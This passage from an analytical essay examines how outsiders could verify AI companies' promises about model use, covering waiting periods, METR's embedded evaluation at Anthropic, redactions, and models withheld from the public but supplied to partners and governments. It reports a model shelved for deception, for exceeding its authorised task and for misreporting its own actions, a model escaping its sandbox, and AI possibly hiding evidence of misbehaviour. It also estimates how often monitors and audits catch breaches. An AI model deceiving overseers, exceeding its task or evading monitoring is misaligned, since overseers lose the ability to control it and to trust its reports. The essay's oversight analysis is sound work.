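The wait matters most when a new model is much better than the last. If one model doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would delay research by 30 days for that generation alone. A forecast that assumes smooth progress could therefore understate the value of the wait if there is a sudden jump, which is the case people fear most.

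Other assumptions push the estimates up. Lifland assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous. A developer that exploited a loose definition of the frontier, or stored up outputs for later, would lose less time. The two sets of figures also aren't independent, since both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. And a single company's wait is a poor guide to when superintelligence arrives if its rivals don't wait.

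Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not delay it that long. In their results, a 14-day wait produces about 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting, but a 60-day wait produces only 2.1. Even if the ratio fell no further, a year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months.

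The wait could also allow time for safety testing. annawang wants it for this reason, and expects some problems in more capable models to take longer to surface, for instance when many copies work together or a model has a long memory. If two weeks of testing exposed a dangerous fault before the model worked on its successor's code, the wait would be worthwhile even if it barely slowed development.

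### Whether to wait longer, or differently

Lifland likes the idea of waiting periods and thinks Anthropic's short version is useful practice. He would still rather pause AI research and development altogether while governments try to negotiate an international agreement, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and a co-author compare waits with the kind of compute cap that Dean and Larsen propose. They rate the cap as about equal or slightly better, but would ideally have both, since a cap slows research immediately while a wait has more lasting benefits. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers to block internal deployment. Caps and waits would also be hard to check for different reasons. An auditor of a cap needs accurate compute totals, which a few misclassified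 jobs would hardly change, whereas an auditor of a wait would need to catch even a few jobs on the new model, because a few well-chosen ones could be the entire violation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more generally to Anthropic racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, and considers the example woefully inadequate. He also thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts its interests, and sometimes doesn't. Someone who shares that view would be more doubtful that Anthropic will keep a voluntary promise, and would need better evidence to be convinced.

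The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the wait, but in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) he proposes that no model should help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. He argues that a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to let customers use a model should trust them even less when the model is building a more powerful one. He also expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help the company's own research, and public alarm may make releases less attractive.

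This would make part of the promise much easier to check, because everyone could see when the waiting period began. It wouldn't reveal a company that was secretly using an unreleased model, so somebody would still have to read the logs. It could also push developers to release a model before it was safe, just to start the waiting period sooner. Patel says companies should take the time they need to build safeguards first, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research. Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models, so under his rule it could not use them to build their successors until 90 days after the pause ended.

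Lengthening the wait would also make it easier to enforce. On the schedule of random visits described earlier, inspectors would catch a breach lasting the full 14 days 21% of the time, and one lasting 60 days 63% of the time. The longer breach is more tempting, since in the simplified calculation it gains 12 days of research instead of 2.8, but the higher chance of detection more than offsets this. To deter the 14-day breach, the penalty would have to be as bad for the company as losing about 11 days of research. For the 60-day breach, the equivalent of about seven days would be enough.

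Both figures assume that an inspector who visits during forbidden use has a 50% chance of recognising it, which is optimistic if the inspector sees only a summary of the logs. A gain of 2.8 days would also be too small to detect from the dates of Anthropic's later releases, so almost all the evidence is inside the company. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. If they had access to the original logs and the staff who created them, they could ask the safety engineer who else was going to use the faster test harness.

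## Evaluators inside the company: METR at Anthropic

Most of the evidence about a training run or an unreleased model is inside the company, so one way to check a promise about either is to place outside evaluators there. In September 2026 Amodei made this the first step of a three-step plan to slow AI development. The later steps were limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. In the first step, each leading AI company would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.

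Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's employees. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. Anthropic, by contrast, invited its evaluators.

Outsiders need inside access because tests of a finished model miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points to the risks of internal use and to risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo has an interest here, since it is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, but the argument applies directly to promises not to train or use a model. A test just before release can't show when the company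 trained the model or who has been using it since.

### The terms of October 2026

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, the nonprofit that had warned about internal use in 2025, was getting employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. The Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* by 春夏冬 (2026) describes their access to internal tools and systems as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment team.

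METR publishes its own results, and Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive information. The company explained that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and gave compute and training information as examples. An outsider checking a promise not to train would most want to see these two kinds of information.

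Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, which rules out owning shares in Anthropic. The company had recently signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Five days after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had begun under an older agreement with weaker terms. The reviewers had only the company's internal risk report as evidence, and Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, a favourable review is weaker evidence when the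 company could have suppressed an unfavourable one, because readers can't know whether it blocked other reviews.

METR had set out its general approach to risk assessments on 14 October. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that this approach allows METR to reveal whether a company used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed.

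### How fast Anthropic was improving its models

In that assessment, published on 5 November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it was mostly done before Anthropic announced the new terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews. They reviewed internal data on benchmark scores (results on standard tests), training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

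According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither asked nor had the chance to try the models themselves. It also did not have unrestricted access to internal systems, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

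| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumptions about task difficulty moves the estimate more, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current speed-up. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, and a researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait just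 as long for a training run to finish.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. That conclusion relied on figures that Anthropic supplied, so METR's analysis would have missed any chips missing from the company's records. METR was measuring the speed of research, so it had no need to search for such chips, and it was not looking for hidden training or forbidden internal use. It also could not have checked whether Anthropic was keeping its promises to delay pretraining and to wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, because Anthropic made those promises after the study had ended.

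### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. According to Brinsa, METR warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

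Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This reason is plausible, particularly for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, but a company with something to hide could also give it.

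Redactions might interfere less with verifying a promise not to train, because a finding such as "No pretraining run above the agreed limit began before January" reveals nothing about how the company trains its models. Apollo Research similarly recommends that an independent party assess training runs by examining the sensitive material and reporting only its conclusion. Inspectors can also confirm that a base holds no nuclear weapons without disclosing sensitive details.

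However, Anthropic's rights in the November assessment covered any non-public information, which would include a secret breach. If METR had found one, it could have disclosed that an important finding depended on redacted material, but the terms do not clearly guarantee that it could have disclosed the finding itself. The two sides could fix this by agreeing beforehand that the evaluator may always publish whether each promise was kept or broken, or that it could not tell.

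### The August risk report

METR's access exposed a problem with one of Anthropic's declarations. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, METR read a private version that was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under twofold, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a speed-up of more than twofold plausible.

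METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. By that measure, the public statement that the speed-up was less than 2 was correct, but it gave readers too low an impression. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

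An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered how close the estimate was to two. This is probably the best evidence so far that inside access is better than relying on a company's word, and METR found the problem by comparing two documents, which required no special technology. The case also shows the limits of checking whether a declaration is correct, since a company that promised to pause once its research had doubled in speed could use a figure of 1.97 to justify continuing.

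### What the same access could show about a promise

Evaluators with access like METR's could learn a lot about the pretraining delay. They could request the dated plans and chip allocations that would show whether the company gave anything up, and ask pretraining staff what they worked on instead.

They could also gather some evidence on whether a company observed the 14-day wait. METR's study recorded when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, including models the company never released. An outsider could not get these dates by watching public launches. If most staff got a new model three days after its training ended, an evaluator would know to examine how the research teams used it over the next 11 days. But one research team could have had the model earlier, and only records of individual use would show that.

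All of this would be good evidence about the systems and people the evaluators knew about, but they would need four more things to conclude that no breach had happened anywhere.

The company would have to list every chip it owns, rents or uses through a partner. The evaluators would then compare the list with invoices and with records from chip suppliers and cloud companies, to look for clusters the company left out.

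**Unannounced checks.** Evaluators who work in the building don't need to arrange a visit, but they give the company notice whenever they have to ask a manager for a particular log. In the November study, Anthropic could also refuse the request. To make unannounced checks, the evaluators would need to open records themselves at times they choose, much as IAEA inspectors arrive at fuel plants on short notice.

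Nobody should be able to alter the logs. The system could send a copy of each entry to an outside party as it is made, so that later changes would show. Outsiders and AI systems might interfere with a log, as well as the company's staff. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise in March 2026 in which a METR employee attacked some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October METR warned that AI systems could start covering up evidence of misbehaviour.

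Evaluators should have a right to continue after a dispute, because a company that has broken its promise has the strongest reason to end their access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which companies had a "silent exit option", which apparently let them withdraw without an announcement. The option may have been a sensible way to persuade companies to try something new, but it would badly weaken a check on a promise. Ideally, a company could not end the access while a question was open. If it could, the terms should at least require the evaluators to announce their departure.

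These requirements are stricter than METR's usual way of working. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI, using existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR said at the time that it had to assume good faith for many of the company's claims, and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. That approach can work well for judging a company's reasoning about risk, but a check on whether a company is keeping a promise has to work even if the company is lying.

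### Periodic or continuous access

METR's study lasted about 11 weeks. A company that knew when such a study would end could wait until then to start a 14-day breach. If the team were permanent, the company would have no end date to wait for, but the team would still have to notice the breach.

If a permanent team had a 2% chance each day of noticing a breach in progress, it would catch a 14-day breach about 25% of the time and a 90-day breach about 84% of the time. If better logs and more staff raised the daily chance to 5%, those figures would rise to about 51% and 99%. So six people who spend most of their time writing risk assessments might add little protection against a short breach, even if they were always on site.

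Periodic access could work nearly as well as continuous access if the logs were complete and could not be altered. An evaluator who visited every three months could then examine the whole period since the last visit. The main disadvantage would be that a breach early in the quarter could go unnoticed for almost three months. Continuous access is most valuable when the records are poor or when a breach must be found in time to stop it.

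### Whether METR is independent enough

Two days after Amodei's proposal drew wide attention, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. Gyges objects that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest. Karpf argues that because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for one. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between Enron, the energy company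 that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor Arthur Andersen.

METR says that it is funded by donations and that its policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest. Its published work is better evidence of its independence. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR has since criticised Anthropic's August report as well.

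These criticisms show that METR will publicly disagree with Anthropic about evidence and wording. But in both cases it agreed with the company that the risk from the models was low. It has not yet had to publish a much more damaging finding, such as that Anthropic secretly broke a promise. METR has also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with companies affected how it designed the pilot with the silent exit.

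The staffing problem looks easier to solve. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which could pay for more evaluators if Anthropic let them in. Additional organisations would also help if they checked separately rather than all relying on the same internal summary. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. If a second evaluator can repeat a test, outsiders can catch the first one's mistakes.

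METR has no good answer to the third objection, because it cannot give itself a legal right to stay. Publicity gives Anthropic a reason not to remove the evaluators, but that reason would be weakest if letting them stay would expose a serious breach. The kind of law Amodei has since suggested could solve this if it let evaluators stay during a dispute and punished companies for obstructing them.

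Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. METR's November assessment fell well short of this standard because of Anthropic's redactions.

Cotra also doubts that "verification" is the right aim for now, because companies' claims about safety are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. This is a fair objection to checking a claim such as "the risk is low", but it applies less to a promise with dates in it. Whether researchers used a new model for capabilities work within 14 days is a question of fact, though Anthropic's wording leaves some cases open to argument.

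### Whether staff can talk to evaluators

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, as Western governments depended on defectors from Biopreparat. A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain that help can be. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

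The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

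Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI used the rule to punish them. Either way, an employee elsewhere in the industry could reasonably conclude that saying too much to an evaluator is dangerous, and might say less.

The choice of interviewees could greatly affect whether an evaluator finds someone who knows about a forbidden training run. Suppose 40 people in a 2,000-person company know about the run, and the evaluator interviews 15 staff, as METR did. If the evaluator chooses them at random from the whole company, the chance of interviewing anyone who knows is roughly 26%. If all 40 work in a department of 200 and the evaluator chooses at random from that department, the chance rises to about 97%.

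But the person also has to speak up. If each person who knows about the run has a 25% chance of revealing it, the evaluator has about a 54% chance of hearing about it from the department. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance falls to 14%, so fear can undo most of the benefit of knowing whom to interview.

A company could reduce the fear by stating in writing that staff may tell the evaluators anything relevant to a promise, including trade secrets, without being punished. The evaluators would then have to protect those secrets, and every outside organisation with access is another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public AI models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

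## Not deploying: models withheld from the public and supplied to partners

Outsiders can see which models a developer has released to the public, which makes a promise not to deploy a model look easier to check than a promise not to train one or use it internally. But a developer can also withhold a model from the public and supply it to dozens of companies, or to an intelligence agency. Whether it has then kept its promise depends on what it meant by "deploy".

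### Four meanings of "not deployed"

A developer that says it has not deployed a model could be making any of four promises. Each promise in the table includes the ones above it.

| Promise | Who could still use the model | What an outsider could observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No general release | Chosen customers, governments, testers and staff | Any breach, by opening an account |
| No commercial supply | Governments, testers and staff | Only what customers announce or leak |
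| No government supply | Testers and staff | Some contracts, but not classified work |
| Testing only | A named test team | Almost nothing, since the evidence is in the developer's access logs |

Opening an account tests only whether the company is withholding the new model from the public, because the public service looks the same whether the company is running the model for nobody or for 200 customers.

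### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic chose not to release to the public in 2026. In the system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic attributes the decision largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company instead offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. It also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, to assess risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

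The partners joined a programme called *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic's announcement named eleven of them: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It mentioned more than 40 others without naming them. Partners could use the model through Anthropic's service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits towards the cost.

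If partners spent all of those credits on output, the model would write 800 billion tokens, or about six million full-length books. A model can therefore do a lot of work for outsiders without a general release.

Anthropic soon widened access, and said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and every new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

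The first general release of a comparable model came later that month. A second Anthropic system card describes one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards for Claude Mythos 5 and supplied it only to trusted partners.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos-class model |
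| --- | --- |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff, who got an early version of Mythos Preview |
| Early April | About 50 partner organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, as they met the security requirements |
| June | The public, with safeguards (Fable 5), and trusted partners, with fewer (Mythos 5) |
| November | The public, with safeguards (Fable 5.2), and vetted organisations, with fewer (Mythos 5.2) |

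Partners therefore had this class of model for about two months, and Anthropic's staff for more than three, before the public had even the restricted form. That is a substantial lead when the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Amodei wrote in an essay quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Anthropic broke no promise by expanding access from 50 partners to 200, since the first system card states that its safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. An outsider who had heard only that Anthropic was "not releasing" the model would have known little about how many people were using it.

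The two forms also make it harder to say which model a promise covers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are "the same underlying model", and that their test results differ only where Fable's safeguards intervene. If Anthropic had promised not to release Mythos 5.2, it could claim to have kept that promise while millions of people used the same weights under another name.

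That may be reasonable if the promise was meant to keep dangerous abilities from the public, but it then depends on how well the safeguards work. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if users could easily bypass the safeguards, Fable would pose much the same risk that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5. Outsiders can at least test the safeguards themselves, because they have access to Fable.

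### A release pause and a shelved model

In November Anthropic announced a broader restriction. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous uses (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had found that the classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

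The release pause has no end date. It lasts until Anthropic decides its classifiers have improved enough, and the statement gives no score they must reach. The pause is separate from the six-week delay to pretraining, but some news coverage confused the two. Johnson describes a six-week delay to a model's public release, while Nolan (2026) reports a delay to training under the headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A reader of either headline might wrongly expect to confirm the delay by watching for a new product in January.

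Outsiders can easily see whether Anthropic releases a new frontier model to the public during the pause, although there is some room to dispute whether a smaller model counts as "frontier". They can't see which launches the company delayed or by how long. Because the pause covers only general release, Anthropic could supply a new model to vetted organisations throughout the pause without breaking its commitment.

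On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It did so only after the Wall Street Journal had reported the decision that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

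Cancelling a launch does not delete the weights, so the company could still study the model, use it internally, supply it to a customer or train it further. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe both inside the company and when it shipped them to users, but this aim did not specify who could use GPT-6.1 Astra from then on.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It may have been a thoroughly repaired version of GPT-6.1 Astra or a largely new model, and users of the public service could not tell which. If the September decision had been a binding promise never to release GPT-6.1 Astra, someone would have had to decide how much retraining was enough for the promise to no longer apply.

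### Supplying governments

Use by government customers is the hardest to see. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built for US national security agencies and less likely than its other models to refuse work with classified material. It said that agencies at the highest level of national security were already using the models, and that only people working in classified environments had access. The public learned about them only because Anthropic chose to announce them.

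A classified network is cut off from the public internet, and the people who use it can't discuss their work. The developer may not see the requests they send to a model there. If the developer delivers a copy of the weights to such a network, its access log ends at the delivery, and any later record belongs to the customer. The developer could then truthfully report that its servers had handled no government requests for a model that an agency was using every day.

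Contract announcements give verifiers a little evidence about whom a developer supplies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced agreements with several AI developers, including Anthropic and Google, worth up to $200 million each. Such announcements show that a relationship exists and the most it could be worth, but not which versions of a model the department received, what safeguards they had or what the department may do with them.

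The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made some of the terms public. The company had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation, accepting the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

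Outsiders learned what the two sides wanted because their dispute went to court. A developer and an agency that agree on terms can keep them private indefinitely, even from someone checking the developer's promise. A customer that regards the developer's continuing influence as a danger will also probably want a copy of the model that the developer can't monitor or switch off. Even an honest developer then can't vouch for how the customer uses it.

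The US government also tests models, which further blurs the line between supply and oversight. In the week before Fable 5's release, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release. The Center for AI Safety notes that several national security organisations share the testing, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA also collects foreign intelligence, and a model that can find software flaws would be useful for that.

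This early access is a sensible precaution if the alternative is to test a model after its public release. But a foreign government would have good reason to doubt that an intelligence agency with a powerful model would only test it. Officials could stretch an exception for "testing" as the Soviet Union stretched the one for defensive research.

The state has a further conflict of interest if it also enforces the promise. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes independent testing for the most capable models and government power to block or reverse their deployment if the risks are unacceptable. Such a law would need to specify whether the government's own use counts as deployment. Otherwise an agency could keep using a model that officials had judged too dangerous for anyone else.

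### Results from a model nobody outside can use

Published outputs can reveal that a developer has a model it is withholding. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Mathematicians could check the proofs themselves, so outsiders could conclude without access to the model that OpenAI had a system capable of research mathematics on a large scale.

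The manuscripts were good evidence that the model existed by 6 October. They did not show when OpenAI had finished training it, whether other customers had used it, or what else it could do.

An accident can have the same effect. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that another unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where the company was running it. Anthropic's partners also left traces. By June they had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and someone following software updates might have noticed the repairs. But companies regularly fix flaws, often without explaining how they found them, so a burst of updates would have been a weak clue on its own.

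A developer's silence is much less informative than its results, and how much less depends on the ability. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has a model with some new ability. If there is an 80% chance that a developer with such a model would have revealed it by now, silence lowers the outsider's estimate to about 5%. The 80% figure might be roughly right for mathematics, since famous proofs bring prestige. If the chance of revealing it is only 10%, silence lowers the estimate to about 18%.

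Abilities useful for hacking are probably closer to the second case. A secret way into a computer system is much less useful once the system's owner learns of it. When Mythos Preview appeared, thezvi observed in the newsletter post *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws it had found instead of helping to fix them. There is no sign that it did, but a company or government that did would have published no system card, and outsiders would have seen little difference, at least for a while. The lack of an announcement is therefore least reassuring for abilities like these, which are among those people would most want to know about.

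Rumours are not a reliable way to learn whether a developer is withholding a model. In late November industry insiders were passing around claims that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reports that the company had not confirmed them and that some experts thought they were overblown or based on mistaken information. Silence from Anthropic would not show whether a rumour was true, because the company might decline to comment on a true one to protect a secret or on a false one to avoid having to answer the next.

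Companies also announce some restraint only after the fact. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Until then, outsiders apparently could not tell the pause from an ordinary period without announcements.

### What outsiders can check

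**Probing public services.** Researchers can send the same difficult problems to a public service every week and look for a sudden improvement, which might reveal that the developer has quietly started serving a new model under an old name. They can also test whether safeguards block the abilities the developer says it is withholding. But probing can't find a separate service for partners, because that service requires a login.

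The more customers a developer supplies, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal what it is using. If each of 200 organisations independently has a 1% chance of revealing an arrangement, the chance that at least one does so is about 87%, compared with about 5% for five organisations. A programme the size of Project Glasswing would be hard to keep secret for long, whereas a sale to one bank and four government agencies might never become public. Disclosure is also less likely if every contract forbids it, because the customers then have the same reason to stay quiet.

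Procurement records, which list what public bodies buy, could reveal some sales to governments. Journalists and rivals can search them without anyone's permission. The records omit classified contracts and would also omit free trials and models that an agency received for testing. Even a public record can fail to show which model was bought. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all carried Mythos Preview on their cloud platforms, so a public body that used a model through one of these platforms might record only a payment for cloud services.

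The strongest check is an audit of the access list, the developer's record of which accounts can use which model. An auditor could compare the list with invoices, logs of the chips that serve customers, and the cloud companies' own records. An account that appears in one of these records but not in another would need explaining.

An accurate access list may name a company without naming the people who use its account. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, and the company responded by cutting off every customer. One plausible explanation is that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest quickly enough. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish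 users' nationality.

Checking the *purpose* of each use is harder still, because a partner looking for flaws in its own software does much the same work as an attacker. Inspectors could check whose software it was, which is easier to establish than the user's intentions, but they would need to see the requests. By default, Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Mythos data for 30 days for safety monitoring. If it then deletes the data, an auditor who visits every 90 days can read only the most recent 30 days of requests. Some security customers with an existing exemption can have Anthropic keep no data. They may have good reasons, since a thief could exploit a list of unrepaired flaws, but an auditor would then have only billing records to show how much they used the model.

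Together these checks are good at detecting a general release and fairly good at detecting a large partner programme. A small commercial sale could escape every check except an audit, and classified supply could escape the audit too unless the auditor has security clearance and the government's cooperation.

### Whether partners should get the model first

The case for restricted deployment is strong when a model's abilities help both attackers and defenders. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone at once, criminals could have started looking for flaws on the same day as the people who had to repair them. A head start lets defenders repair some flaws first. People outside the programme also benefit. For example, when a company that supplies software to hospitals fixes a flaw, every hospital that installs the update is safer.

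In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If that was right, withholding Mythos Preview from everyone would have used up the defenders' head start. Outside testing also requires some access, because if a developer shares its model with no one, everyone else has to rely on the developer's own account of the risks.

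The main objection to an exception for partners is that it can make a promise not to deploy meaningless. Project Glasswing's named partners include some of the largest companies in the world, and several of them develop AI themselves. They received a model that their smaller competitors could not buy, while Anthropic earned revenue and learned from how they used it. If a rival developer had held back its own model in return for a promise from Anthropic, it could fairly complain that it had given up sales while Anthropic had not. Each additional partner is also a possible source of misuse.

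The programme's purpose gives Anthropic a reason to expand it. Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. If it vetted them and gave them all access, it could still say there had been no general release, but the restriction would be much weaker than it was with 50 partners.

Which side is right depends on why the developer made the promise, and the wording "we will not deploy" doesn't show the reason. If the aim is to keep a hacking tool away from criminals, careful supply to people who maintain important software probably serves it better than total secrecy. If developers have agreed to hold back so that none of them profits from racing ahead, supplying even one paying customer defeats the purpose. If a foreign state is concerned about military advantage, it will care little about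 supply to the banks and a great deal about supply to one intelligence agency.

### Wording that would close the gap

A developer that wants others to be able to hold it to the strictest promise could write something like this:

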